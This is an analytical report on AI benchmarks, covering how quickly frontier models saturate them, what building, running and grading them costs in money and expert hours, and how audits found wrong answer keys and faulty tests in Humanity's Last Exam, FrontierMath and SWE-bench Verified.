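These figures give a rough measure of how fast the frontier is moving. Capability rose by 20 points in the 14 months between Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) and GPT-5 (August 2025), or about 17 points a year. It rose by another 24 points in the 15 months from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5.2, or about 19 a year, though stopping at GPT-6 Astra in September would give about 15. By this measure, progress has been fast since mid-2024 but has not clearly accelerated. It may be starting to, since Stewart describes the November score as higher than the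 trend among earlier reasoning models had predicted.

The slope has a large effect on how long a benchmark lasts. Epoch AI compares ARC-AGI with WeirdML, a test of unusual machine learning tasks. The two are equally difficult, but ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21 and WeirdML has a slope of 0.08. Models need to gain about 13 points of capability to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, and about 35 points on WeirdML. If the frontier advances by 18 points a year, that takes nine months on ARC-AGI and nearly two years on WeirdML. WeirdML lasts longer but is less precise, since two similar models will get similar scores on it. *A benchmark is a sensor* extends this idea by including the noise in each benchmark's results to estimate the range of capability over which the benchmark is sensitive.

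A combined index can link old benchmarks to new ones, but it still depends on someone building the new ones in time. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores, adjusted to put benchmarks on a common range, lie between 10% and 90%. If new models scored above 90% on nearly every benchmark, the index would exclude them.

A single number also hides differences between subjects. Epoch AI calculates separate versions for mathematics and software engineering. GPT-6 Astra scored 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. A mathematics benchmark and a programming benchmark of equal difficulty may therefore wear out at different times. A problem with using the scale to detect a sudden speed-up also remains unsolved. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* explains that its method looks for a single moment when progress changes pace,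 but a real acceleration might be gradual.

### Are lives getting shorter?

Complaints that benchmarks don't last predate today's chatbots. *Dynabench* (Kiela et al., 2021) reported that models had once taken decades to pass estimates of human performance on a benchmark, but now did so within a few years. MNIST, a set of handwritten digits from the 1990s, was one of the slow cases. On GLUE, a set of language tasks from 2018, models passed non-expert humans so quickly that its builders released a harder successor in 2019, a little over a year later.

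GLUE is evidence that very short benchmark lives are not new. It lasted about as long by the human yardstick as GPQA Diamond did by the 80% yardstick several years later. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott et al., 2022) examined 3,765 benchmarks for language and vision. It found that a large share had quickly approached saturation, many others had never come into wide use, and scores often rose in unpredictable bursts. Such bursts still happen. On Terminal-Bench Science, a test of scientific work on a computer, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 22% and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, scored 65%.

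Benchmark lives seem to be getting shorter partly because of selective memory. People remember MNIST because researchers used it for so long, and have mostly forgotten the old benchmarks that nobody needed after a year, so past lives look longer than they were. Recent lives look shorter than they are, because only those that have already ended can be measured, which leaves out the benchmarks still in use.

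Averaging only the benchmarks that have already worn out can make useful lives seem to be getting shorter when they aren't. Suppose that builders release ten benchmarks at the start of every year, of which five last one year and five last five years. By the end of 2026, all ten from 2018 have worn out, after an average of three years. Of the ten from 2025, only the five short-lived ones have worn out, after an average of one year. The average has fallen by two-thirds, even though the full set from 2025 will last as long as the set from 2018 did.

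The same bias affects the study by Deveci and Ataman, who collected the scores that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had reported on 52 benchmarks up to August 2025. At least one model had reached 80% on 27 of them. Among the other 25 benchmarks, 15 dated from 2025, eight from 2024 and two from earlier years. Deveci and Ataman describe this as a striking sign of rapid saturation, but unsolved benchmarks would be mostly new whenever models are improving, whether or not benchmark lives were getting shorter. They also write that models had passed nearly all the benchmarks from before 2025, but ten of those remained unsolved, so models had passed at most 27 out of 37, or 73%.

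A higher first score could also shorten a benchmark's life. The ECI formula gives the time it takes to go from a benchmark's first score to a later one, so it can be used to compare this effect with that of faster progress. The table shows how long a hypothetical benchmark would take to reach 90%.

| What changes | First score | Progress per year | Slope | Time to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
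| Nothing | 5% | 18 points | 0.15 | 23 months |
| Easier start | 40% | 18 points | 0.15 | 12 months |
| Faster progress | 5% | 36 points | 0.15 | 11 months |
| Steeper slope | 5% | 18 points | 0.30 | 11 months |

Each of the three changes cuts a benchmark's life roughly in half, so a short life doesn't prove that progress has sped up. An easier start is unlikely to explain the running cases. GPT-3 got 44% on MMLU and GPT-4 got 39% on GPQA Diamond, and guessing would get about 25% on either test. The first scores on Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath were all below 10%, with little or no help from guessing. Builders have been making tests harder at release, which has probably kept benchmark lives from getting even shorter.

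A steep slope may explain much of Tier 4's short life. If a model at GPT-5's level would have scored 10% on it, reaching 98% with a gain of only 16 points implies a slope of nearly 0.4, well above ARC-AGI's. The corrected answers probably exaggerate this figure. Still, problems that are all extremely hard in a similar way may be solved at about the same time. A builder who wants a benchmark to last longer could include problems of many different difficulties, as MirrorCode's builders did with programs of different sizes.

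Benchmark lifespans are harder to compare over time because people have changed what they count as the end of a benchmark's life. GPQA Diamond came out in November 2023. OpenAI's o1 passed the expert score on it after ten months, o3 passed 80% after 13, and Artificial Analysis retired it after 34. Kiela and colleagues measured the time to the first of these milestones, and Deveci and Ataman measured the time to the second. Comparing an old benchmark's time to retirement with a new one's time to passing human experts would show a large drop in lifespan, mostly because the two endpoints are different.

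Builders can also change the test itself by removing easy questions. CritPt v2 is a set of 70 research-level physics questions. Before adding it to the index, Artificial Analysis removed the 30 that seven leading models had answered correctly in all five attempts. GPT-6 Astra scored 72% on the remaining 40. If it can also answer the 30 removed questions, its score on the full set would be about 84%. By Deveci and Ataman's definition, the full test would then be saturated and the shortened one would not. Removing easy questions helps to rank models, but it makes the benchmark seem further from saturation than the full set is.

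The best recent evidence that benchmarks' lives are getting shorter is how often Artificial Analysis has had to revise its index. The January 2026 version dropped MMLU-Pro and two other widely used tests (VentureBeat, *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index*). The next revisions came in June, September and October. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced three tests with newer versions meant to separate the best models more clearly. By the end of October, it had dropped or replaced all three of the newer versions. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists 14 retired tests, several of them earlier versions of current ones.

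Four months is much shorter than any of the lives in the first table, but it doesn't measure quite the same thing. Artificial Analysis retires tests partly to make its index more like real work, and one of June's three new versions ranks models by direct comparison, so it has no maximum score. The company also said that it had held back changes to keep the index stable, but decided in September that the best models were improving too quickly to wait for the next full version. In October's index, the best scores ranged from 33% to 78% on the seven of nine tests for which Artificial Analysis gave plain percentages.

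## What a hard benchmark costs in money and expert hours

Artificial Analysis replaces saturated tests in its index with new ones that someone has paid to build. The costs that benchmark builders publish are hard to compare because one group reports prizes, another reports hourly wages, and a third reports what it paid for old work samples. Most builders also leave out the salaries of the people who ran the project. Comparing the benchmarks' costs therefore requires some guesses about wages and working times.

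### Questions and tasks that already existed

MMLU was probably cheap for its size, because students copied its 15,908 questions from free websites. *From KMMLU-Redux to KMMLU-Pro* (2025) describes a similar job in South Korea that gives a rough idea of the cost. Twenty-three people spent eight working days converting exam papers into structured text. They earned $8.83 an hour on average and about $14,000 in total, which implies nearly 1,600 hours of work. If Hendrycks and colleagues needed the same number of hours and paid students $20 an hour, collecting MMLU's questions cost about $32,000, or $2 each.

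Published pay for other tests of this kind is also modest. *MRMR* (2025), a test of searching through text and images, paid $7 an hour. An annotator needed ten minutes to label an existing question and a second person needed four to check it, so each question cost about $1.60. *LLMEval-Fair* (2025) reports a larger bill of $48,700 for 38 experts who annotated and cleaned its data, or about $1,300 each.

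SWE-bench reused existing work too. Jimenez and colleagues filtered their 90,000 pull requests with software, so building the benchmark mainly took their own time and some computing. Once such software exists, adding another thousand tasks costs very little. They collected another 19,000 tasks for training a model in much the same way, after dropping the rule that a pull request had to change the project's tests. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) describes a fully automated successor with 1,319 tasks from 93 projects and monthly updates that ideally need no manual work.

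The expensive part came later, when OpenAI had developers check the SWE-bench tasks. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that 93 Python developers screened 1,699 tasks. Three people labelled each task, producing 5,097 sets of labels. They rejected 68% of the tasks, and OpenAI kept 500 of the rest, so each task kept required about ten sets of labels. The announcement gives neither pay nor hours. If each set took half an hour and the developers earned $60 an hour, the screening took about 2,550 hours and cost about $153,000, or $306 per task kept.

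The developers also estimated that more than 90% of the tasks in the final set would take an experienced engineer less than an hour each. Even if a set of labels took only ten minutes, screening took 1.7 hours of labour per task kept, which is longer than most of the tasks would take to solve.

### Questions written by experts

For GPQA, specialists had to write every question, and other specialists and skilled non-experts then had to attempt it. The METR researcher who doubts that benchmarks can keep setting upper bounds puts the price at about a hundred thousand dollars, and recalls that it shocked many academics in 2024. This is a round figure from an outsider, but it allows a full conversion into comparable units:

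- $100,000 divided by 448 questions is $223 per question.
- At an assumed wage of $100 an hour, $100,000 buys 1,000 hours, or 2.2 hours per question.
- A model first passed 80% on GPQA Diamond after 13 months, so the benchmark cost about $7,700 for each month before that.

The cost per question depends on which questions are counted, and the cost per month depends on the end date used. Developers often report results for only the 198 Diamond questions, and dividing the full cost among those gives $505 per question. Artificial Analysis kept using the test for 34 months, and spreading the cost over that period lowers the monthly figure to $2,900.

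The published figure for Humanity's Last Exam is $500,000 in prizes. Phan and colleagues offered $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. That averages $200 for each of the 2,500 public questions, but nearly four in five of them can't have won a prize. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper, and many contributors must have valued that more than a small chance of winning one.

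The prizes therefore understate how much work went into the exam. The models failed to answer about 13,000 questions, which then went to human reviewers, so the $500,000 in prizes averages $38 per question. If each question took two hours to write and the writer's time was worth $50 an hour, the writing alone would have taken 26,000 hours, worth $1.3 million, and a group that had to pay for this labour would need more than $500,000 to repeat the exercise. That estimate excludes the time spent reviewing questions and writing those that the models answered correctly.

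Epoch AI has said that FrontierMath required substantial resources, but it has not published the cost. An outsider used Epoch AI's job advertisements to estimate it at $400,000 to $2 million. The advertisements offered a project lead $200,000 a year for about seven months, and contractors $300 to $1,000 per problem, depending on quality. Full-time contractors would also get $2,000 a month.

The estimate assumes about 1,000 problems, but OpenAI commissioned 300. The last two columns of the table apply the same assumptions to 300 problems.

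| Case | Fee per problem | Full-time contractors, for three months | Overheads | Total for 1,000 problems | Total for 300 problems | Cost per problem, if 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $300 | None | None | $400,000 | $190,000 | $630 |
| Medium | $500 | 10 | 30% | $860,000 | $400,000 | $1,340 |
| High | $1,000 | 60 | 50% | $2.2 million | $1.1 million | $3,800 |

The correction roughly halves the total but raises the cost per problem, because the project lead and contractors produce fewer problems in the corrected estimate. If Epoch AI also paid for many problems that it rejected, the true total is between those in the two columns. The high case probably overstates contractor costs, since it treats all of the roughly 60 contributing mathematicians as full-time contractors, but none of the cases includes a separate allowance for reviewers.

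### Tasks taken from professional work

Benchmarks of professional work are based on tasks that people already do for pay, so the hours are easier to count. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,320 tasks collected from professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. On average, a task takes 8.6 hours and is worth $391, calculated from typical wages rather than what OpenAI paid. A few very long tasks raise the average time. The median is four hours, and the longest task takes 605.

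Each task also went through about five human reviews. If professionals made every piece of work from scratch at the implied wage of $45 an hour, and each review took an hour, the whole set would have cost about $816,000, or $618 per task. OpenAI would have had to pay at least two or three times that wage for GDPval to have cost millions, as Adamczewski guesses. This is plausible, because OpenAI recruited people who had worked at firms such as Goldman Sachs, and few of them would have accepted typical wages for their occupation.

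Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, found a much cheaper source of long tasks. They bought finished projects, such as animations, product designs and games, from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork. The average project in the final set had taken 29 hours and cost $633 to produce. The freelancers sold their projects for an average of $41 each, since they had already done the work for someone else.

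At that price, the 550 projects that the freelancers supplied cost about $22,600. The final set has 240 projects, including some from other sources, so spending on purchases was about $94 per project kept. Mazeika and colleagues got tasks that represent more than 6,000 hours of work. The $22,600 doesn't cover the work of cleaning the material over several rounds, following up missing files and building software to display dozens of file types. The method also depends on finding freelancers with the right to sell what they made for a client.

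A builder who wants more precise scores has to pay for more test cases, whatever their difficulty. *The AI Productivity Index* (Bencheck, Vidgen and colleagues, 2025) expanded its test of banking, consulting, law and medicine from 50 held-out cases per job to 100. Doubling the cases roughly doubles the work of writing and checking them, but it cuts sampling error by only about 29%, because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of cases.

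### Does a harder item cost more?

The last column of the table below divides each total by the number of months from release until a model first passed 80%. No model had passed 80% on Humanity's Last Exam by September 2026, so its monthly cost is at most the figure shown. The FrontierMath figure is based on the assumption that a model had passed 80% on Tiers 1–3 by that date, 22 months after release. If a model passed earlier, the monthly cost would be higher.

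| Benchmark | Total, and what it covers | Basis | Dollars per item | Hours per item | Dollars per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | $32,000, collection | Illustration: assumed hours and wage | 2 | 0.1 | 1,100 |
| GPQA | $100,000, building | Outside figure; hours assume $100 an hour | 223 | 2.2 | 7,700 |
| SWE-bench Verified | $153,000, screening | Illustration: assumed hours and wage | 306 | 5.1 | 10,200 |
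| Humanity's Last Exam | $500,000, prizes | Published; hours assume two per reviewed question | 200 | 10.4 | At most 25,000 |
| FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 | $190,000 to $1.1 million, building | Outside estimate, adjusted to 300 problems; hours assume fees of $100 an hour | 630 to 3,800 | 3 to 10 | At least 8,600 to 52,000 |
| GDPval | $816,000, tasks and reviews | Illustration: published task times, assumed review time and pay | 618 | 13.6 | Not calculated |
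| Remote Labor Index | $22,600, work samples | Calculated from published average fee | 94 | Sellers had already done the work | Not calculated |

Among the four benchmarks made of questions with set answers, harder questions seem to cost more. From easiest to hardest, judged by early models' scores, they are MMLU at $2 per question, GPQA Diamond at $223, Humanity's Last Exam at $200 and FrontierMath at $630 or more. Humanity's Last Exam cost less than GPQA Diamond only because it relied on free labour. If its writers' time was worth $1.3 million, each question cost $520.

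The pattern does not hold once the other benchmarks are included. SWE-bench tasks cost almost nothing to collect, yet the best early model solved 2%. In the first test of the Remote Labor Index, the best AI agent completed 2.5% of the projects, which had cost about $94 each. *EternalMath* (2026) describes research-level mathematics problems on which the best model tested scored 49%. They cost less than $10 each in model use, because AI models turn theorems from recent papers into questions and a program calculates the answers. That price excludes the work of the people who designed the system and audited samples of its output, but even with a large allowance for that work, the problems would probably be far cheaper than FrontierMath's.

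Builders got hard items cheaply when they found work that someone had already done. They paid much more when an expert had to invent a question, and still more when several experts had to check it. How a benchmark is built therefore affects its cost at least as much as its difficulty does. This is a problem for Esposito and Zhang's claim that difficulty raises cost at an increasing rate. In their model, they assume that each level of difficulty has one lowest cost, but a new method can lower that cost at every level.

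Even for the four benchmarks that fit the pattern, the cost figures don't isolate the effect of difficulty. The FrontierMath estimate includes a project lead's salary, for example, while the figure for Humanity's Last Exam covers only prizes. Both projects paid several times more for the best questions than for ordinary ones, but a question's quality also depends on its clarity and originality. The best evidence would come from one builder using the same method at two levels of difficulty. Epoch AI did something close to this when it built FrontierMath's Tier 4 after Tiers 1–3, so its accounts could show how much more the harder problems cost.

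Prices in the Remote Labor Index suggest that costs rise roughly in line with project length. The average project cost $633 and took 29 hours, or about $22 an hour. Dividing the median price of $200 by the median time of 11.5 hours gives about $17 an hour. Longer projects may therefore cost slightly more per hour, although the median price and the median time may come from different projects. These prices cover the work itself but not the cost of turning it into a benchmark.

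### The cost of running a test

A builder pays for a benchmark once, but testers pay again for every new model. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, studied these running costs on GPQA Diamond, SWE-bench Verified and a set of competition mathematics problems. For each model, they multiplied the amount of text it read and wrote during the test by the lowest price on the market at the time. Their prices run from April 2024 to November 2025. They then fitted this equation for each benchmark:

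log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time

The price is the cost of running the whole benchmark on one model. The logit function stretches out scores near 0% and 100%, where each further point is harder to gain, and β₂ gives the rate at which the price changes for a fixed score. Gundlach and colleagues excluded any model that an earlier one had beaten on both price and score. Among the remaining models, the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 per year. The estimate for SWE-bench Verified is much less certain because it uses only 21 prices.

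Meanwhile, the cost of running the best models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 per year, because the models were larger and wrote much more before answering. If testing the best model costs $1,000 today, then at these rates, testing a model with the same score in a year would cost $100 to $200, but testing the new best model would cost $3,000 to $18,000.

Part of the apparent progress on a benchmark comes from this extra spending. Gundlach and colleagues found that scores on GPQA Diamond improved only about half as fast when they held the cost of running the test constant. In an extreme case they cite, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run one version of its o3 model on ARC-AGI. They recommend that evaluators publish the cost of a run along with its score.

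Cottier (2025), in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, estimated that the price of a given score fell much faster, by a factor of between 9 and 900 per year. Gundlach and colleagues say their results differ from such estimates partly because earlier work compared prices per token. A newer model may cost less per token but use many more tokens. Gundlach and colleagues also had data on far more models and left out the first months of the market, when prices may have fallen unusually fast.

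Cottier's main point holds at the slower rate too. He expected thorough testing to cost perhaps millions of dollars a year, and the abilities it revealed to soon become cheap enough for many people to use. If prices fall by a factor of 5 to 10 per year, something that costs $10,000 today will cost $100 to $400 in two years. A safety tester who wants to know now what ordinary users will be able to do by then must spend 25 to 100 times as much as those users will, so a test on a small budget gives a poor upper bound on their abilities even in the near future.

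Running a benchmark can cost more than building one. The attempts made for the launch of FrontierMath Erdős cost more than $220,000, over twice the figure for building GPQA. Under the benchmark's standard limit of $300 per conjecture, testing one model on all 68 conjectures can cost up to $20,400, so testing ten models could cost nearly as much as the launch attempts.

When people grade the results, labour can cost more than computing. For GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues sampled each model three times on 220 tasks and had three experts grade each sample. That makes 1,980 comparisons per model, which took over an hour each on average. At $45 an hour, grading one model would cost about $89,000. Grading all seven models would take nearly 14,000 hours, more than the 11,400 hours professionals would need to do all 1,320 tasks. The real total may be lower, because graders could rank more than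 two pieces of work at a time.

Grading was much quicker for the Remote Labor Index, although its projects are longer. Three people each spent about 11 minutes judging each AI submission, which comes to a total of 131 hours per model for the 230 private projects. One reason is that graders mainly had to decide whether a reasonable client would accept the work, and most submissions clearly failed. For example, a grader can quickly reject an eight-second video when the client asked for eight minutes. Mazeika and colleagues expect graders to agree less often as AI work becomes more complex, and suggest using more experienced graders and giving them more time. Both changes would make the benchmark more expensive to run as it became more useful for comparing good models.

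Automatic grading can remove most of this cost. *DRBench Pro* (2026), which tests AI agents on writing research reports, used a Gemini model to grade 2,304 reports for $629, or 27 cents each. To check the method, people with doctoral-level training labelled 12 reports against an average of 308 criteria per report. Two people independently labelled each report on every criterion, which at one minute per label would take about ten hours of their combined time per report.

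The saving is worth having only if the automatic grader is reliable. GDPval's automatic grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. The grader, itself an OpenAI model, agreed less with experts about the work of OpenAI's strongest models. It also couldn't reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks. Patwardhan and colleagues offer the grader as a cheaper option but still recommend human experts.

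### Is money or expertise scarcer?

Anthropic's estimated spending on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 is nearly $10 billion, or about $4.5 million an hour. Building all seven benchmarks in the table cost about $3.6 million, even using the original upper estimate of $2 million for FrontierMath. At that rate, Anthropic would spend the same amount in 48 minutes, or in eight hours if the true costs were ten times as high.

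For a university group or a small nonprofit, $100,000 for a set of questions can be a serious obstacle, and testing each new model costs extra. Money therefore limits independent benchmarks, although not the industry as a whole.

Developers also pay experts to create training tasks, so benchmark builders have to compete with developers for the experts' time. If a company with Anthropic's computing bill spent 1% as much on human-made training tasks, it would spend $100 million a quarter, enough to pay for 50 benchmarks at the upper estimate for FrontierMath. Independent builders would be minor customers in such a market, and a shortage of experts would affect them first.

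micro1 paid only modest premiums for hard tasks, which doesn't suggest a severe shortage of experts so far. The hours also look manageable. If a FrontierMath problem takes ten hours to write, 300 problems take 3,000 hours, or 50 hours for each of 60 mathematicians. GDPval drew on 44 occupations whose workers together earn $3 trillion a year, and building it took only a tiny share of those workers' time.

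Finding the right people is harder than one would expect from the total hours. OpenAI accepted fewer than 10% of those who applied to write GDPval tasks. It needed at least five professionals in each of 44 occupations, or at least 220 people, which implies more than 2,200 applicants. Candidates also had to pass an interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz.

Good reviewers were even scarcer. OpenAI's researchers first read all the tasks themselves to see which contributors did consistently good work. They trained those people as reviewers, and later trained the best reviewers to lead and choose others. Higher pay would attract more applicants, but a benchmark builder can't tell which applicants will be good reviewers until they have done some work, so selecting them adds to lead time even when money is plentiful.

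Humanity's Last Exam was short of money and reviewers' time. Its reviewers didn't have to verify a solution fully if that would take more than five minutes. An hour of expert checking for each of the 13,000 questions, at $100 an hour, would have cost $1.3 million. This is more than twice the prize pool, but Anthropic spends that much on computing in about 17 minutes. The organisers would also have had to find people who could follow the solutions in more than a hundred subjects. Instead, they released the exam and then offered a bounty to anyone who found a major error.

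## Wrong answers in expert-written benchmarks and the cost of finding them

During 2025 and 2026, auditors found serious faults in Humanity's Last Exam, FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified, although experts had written or screened every item. Models had failed some of these items for months because the answer key or the scoring program was wrong. The faults made the benchmarks look harder and slower to saturate than they were, and experts spent a lot of time finding them.

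### How a wrong key looks like headroom

Suppose a share e of a benchmark's items have wrong answer keys. A perfect solver gets the other items right and loses the point on nearly all of these, so the ceiling is about 1 − e. More generally, a model's expected score is

a(1 − e) + ge

where a is the share of sound items it answers correctly and g is its chance of matching a wrong key. On hard short-answer questions g is usually close to zero, unless the model makes the same mistake as the author or has memorised the key.

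The table applies this to an invented model that answers 90% of sound items correctly and never matches a wrong key.

| Share of wrong keys (e) | Ceiling | Model's score | Apparent headroom, up to 100% | Real headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 81% | 19 points | 9 points |
| 18% | 82% | 74% | 26 points | 8 points |
| 29% | 71% | 64% | 36 points | 7 points |
| 42% | 58% | 52% | 48 points | 6 points |

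The model is equally good in every row, but its score passes 80%, the threshold Deveci and Ataman use for saturation, only in the first row. A reader can't tell from the score alone which row applies. A score of 52% could also come from a much weaker model on a sound test.

### Is the model wrong, or the author?

Almost any adult can check MMLU's question about the list from 25 to 100, but a typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist hours, and few people know enough about its subject to try. A busy reviewer is likely to read the author's solution instead of solving the problem, and may accept the same plausible mistake the author made.

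The usual way of selecting hard questions also favors questions with wrong answer keys. Phan and colleagues kept questions that models failed, and models fail almost every question with a wrong key. Suppose that 5% of 70,000 questions have wrong keys, and that models fail those 3,500 along with 9,500 sound ones. Then 27% of the 13,000 questions that go on to human review have wrong keys. The totals of 70,000 and 13,000 roughly match the attempts and failures logged for Humanity's Last Exam, but the 5% is hypothetical.

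If several good models agree on an answer that differs from the key, the key is worth checking. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes a test of this method by Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder. They gave 5,406 MMLU questions to 12 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 69 questions, all 12 models agreed on an answer that differed from the key. Yue and Vance could settle 63 of these disputes, and the key was wrong in every one. One question asked how importing a Chinese-made entertainment system affects US net exports and GDP. According to the key, both fall. The models answered that GDP stays the same, which is right because the purchase adds as much to consumption as the import subtracts from net exports.

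The method missed many errors, though. An earlier expert review had corrected the answer keys for 85 of these questions, and every model's answer differed from the original key on only 34 of them.

It should also work less well on harder questions. The next table compares two invented tests, each with 1,000 items and 50 wrong keys.

| | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong keys that the models unanimously oppose | 45 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
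| Sound keys that the models unanimously oppose | 10 of 950 | 100 of 950 |
| Share of disputes in which the key is wrong | 82% | 9% |

On the hard test, the models answer fewer questions correctly and make more of the same mistakes. An expert would have to work through 110 difficult questions to find ten with wrong answer keys.

Models share mistakes. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) examines three models on MMStar, a set of questions about images. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time, compared with about 26% if their mistakes had been unrelated. Agreement between models is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement between independent experts.

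*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) applies a looser rule to cybersecurity questions, flagging any question on which at least half of the models chose the same answer and the key gave a different one. An automated check of 998 flagged questions found that the key was wrong in 24% and right in 65%. Two people reviewed a sample of 50 of the check's decisions and confirmed 46. The looser rule probably explains some of the difference from MMLU.

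### The FrontierMath audit

Early human reviews of FrontierMath found that about one problem in 20 needed correction, according to *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an account of the audit by the consultancy Digital Applied. In January 2026, Epoch AI found faults in two Tier 4 problems. One had an error in its grading program, and GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2 Pro received credit after Epoch AI corrected it. The other was misstated, and GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2 Pro solved the corrected version. Epoch AI also found a public problem whose wording didn't match the question its author meant to ask. Several models had correctly answered the question as worded.

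On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems in its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. It believed most of the flags were valid but planned a thorough human review before releasing new scores. On 12 June, it released version 2, which addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

| Part | Problems in version 1 | Corrected | Removed | Share with errors | Problems in version 2 |
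|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% | 295 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% | 43 |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% | 338 |

The AI-assisted review had flagged about a third of the benchmark by May. The final count of 147 faulty problems is about 30 higher, so the review had probably not found everything by then. The final error rate is about eight times the rate from the early human reviews. If those reviews covered a representative sample, they missed roughly seven out of eight errors. Stewart describes the errors as "small but critical", which helps explain how mathematicians could overlook them.

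There is no sign that the corrections favoured OpenAI, which funded FrontierMath's development and, like other AI developers, benefits when scores rise. Stewart reports that scores rose for all models while their order stayed similar, and that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led the new ranking with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4.

### GPT-5.5 on Tier 4, before and after

The effect on a single model's score could be very large. Digital Applied reports that GPT-5.5 scored about 35% on version 1 of Tier 4 and 72.5% on version 2. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* puts the version 2 score at about 75%.

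A score of 35% corresponds to 17 of the 48 secret problems. The table shows how far the corrections could have raised that score, assuming that all 17 solutions still count and that all 12 corrected problems were secret.

| Step | Solved | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 17 of 48 | 35% |
| Remove the seven unusable problems | 17 of 41 | 41% |
| Add all 12 corrected problems as solved | 29 of 41 | 71% |
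| Reported score on version 2 | About 30 of 41 | 72.5% to 75% |

The corrections could explain almost the whole rise only if GPT-5.5 solved every corrected problem. More likely, it solved most of them, along with a few problems that had no errors but that it had missed before. The margin of error on the second score is about seven points, so chance may also explain part of the rise.

Google's AI co-mathematician scored 48% on the original set and 76% on the corrected one. Its first score corresponds to 23 of the 48 problems, or 79% of the 29 that needed no change, so its second score is about what one would expect if the system had not improved. The comparison is imperfect because the system had no limit on computing in the first test.

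These figures also change how to interpret earlier evidence that FrontierMath was still hard for models. When GPT-5.4 Pro set its record in early 2026, Epoch AI reported that models had solved only 20 of the 48 problems in any attempt. If none of those 20 was faulty, about 19 of the 28 unsolved problems were, which left only about nine sound problems unsolved.

Similarly, in October 2025 Burnham may well have spent many of the thousand extra attempts with GPT-5 on FrontierMath problems with wrong answers. Models had already solved 57% of the benchmark's problems at least once, and the extra attempts, made on ten of the unsolved problems, solved none of them. The audit later found that 58% of the problems were sound. The two percentages are probably close partly by coincidence, since models can sometimes get credit on a faulty problem, and even Fable 5 failed 13% of the problems in the corrected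 Tiers 1–3.

### Humanity's Last Exam

FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search scientific literature, noticed errors after testing its agents on the biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It used experts and AI to compare the answers and the reasoning behind them with published research. In 2025 it estimated that 29% (± 3.7 points) of the text-only questions in these subjects had answers that directly conflicted with peer-reviewed evidence. FutureHouse blamed the incentives for contributors, who needed questions that models would fail. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* also points to the exam's brief reviews.

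Evidence that contradicts part of the reasoning behind an answer doesn't always prove the answer wrong. One dispute, about what snakeflies eat, depended on whether these insects had ever lived in New Zealand. One side said nobody had ever found a snakefly there. According to the Encyclopedia of Insects, however, snakeflies were introduced to New Zealand around 1900 but failed to establish themselves.

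The exam's maintainers replied in September 2025 with their own check. The revised paper by Phan and colleagues reports an error rate of 18% on a health-focused subset, or 25% when they relied on a single expert, which they considered close to FutureHouse's method.

The difference between 18% and 25% could come entirely from reviewers' mistakes. If 18% of the answers are wrong, a single reviewer who catches them all but also objects to 9% of the correct ones would reject about 25% of the answers. Adding a second reviewer removes many false objections but roughly doubles the cost of the check.

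Even the lower estimate affects how long the exam seems to last before models saturate it. If 18% of all its answers were wrong, the maximum score would be 82%, and a model would have to answer 98% of the remaining questions correctly to score 80%. Claude Fable 5.1, at 65%, would be 17 points below the maximum instead of 35. Neither estimate covers the exam's other subjects, so applying 18% to the whole exam would require checking those too.

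Several groups have since made cleaner subsets of HLE. FutureHouse released one called HLE Bio/Chem Gold. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) describes another, HLE-Verified, which separates questions into verified, revised and uncertain ones. The uncertain category is sensible, because a reviewer who can't settle a question would otherwise have to approve a doubtful answer or discard a question that might be sound. Artificial Analysis now uses another subset, HLE-Diamond.

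### Tests that reject working code

SWE-bench Verified was meant to avoid this kind of problem, as OpenAI had kept only tasks that passed a screening by developers. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported serious faults in 82 (59.4%) of the 138 tasks reviewed, out of the benchmark's 500. OpenAI chose these 138 because its o3 model had not consistently solved them in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported.

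In 49 of these, the tests were too narrow because they required details the task description didn't mention. One task asked for an improvement to Pylint, a program that checks Python code. The tests required a function called "get_annotation", but the description never gave that name, so a working solution that used another name would fail. In another 26 tasks, the tests were too wide and checked for extra features. For example, a change to the mathematics library SymPy had fixed three bugs. The task described one of them, but the tests covered all three. The remaining seven tasks had other faults.

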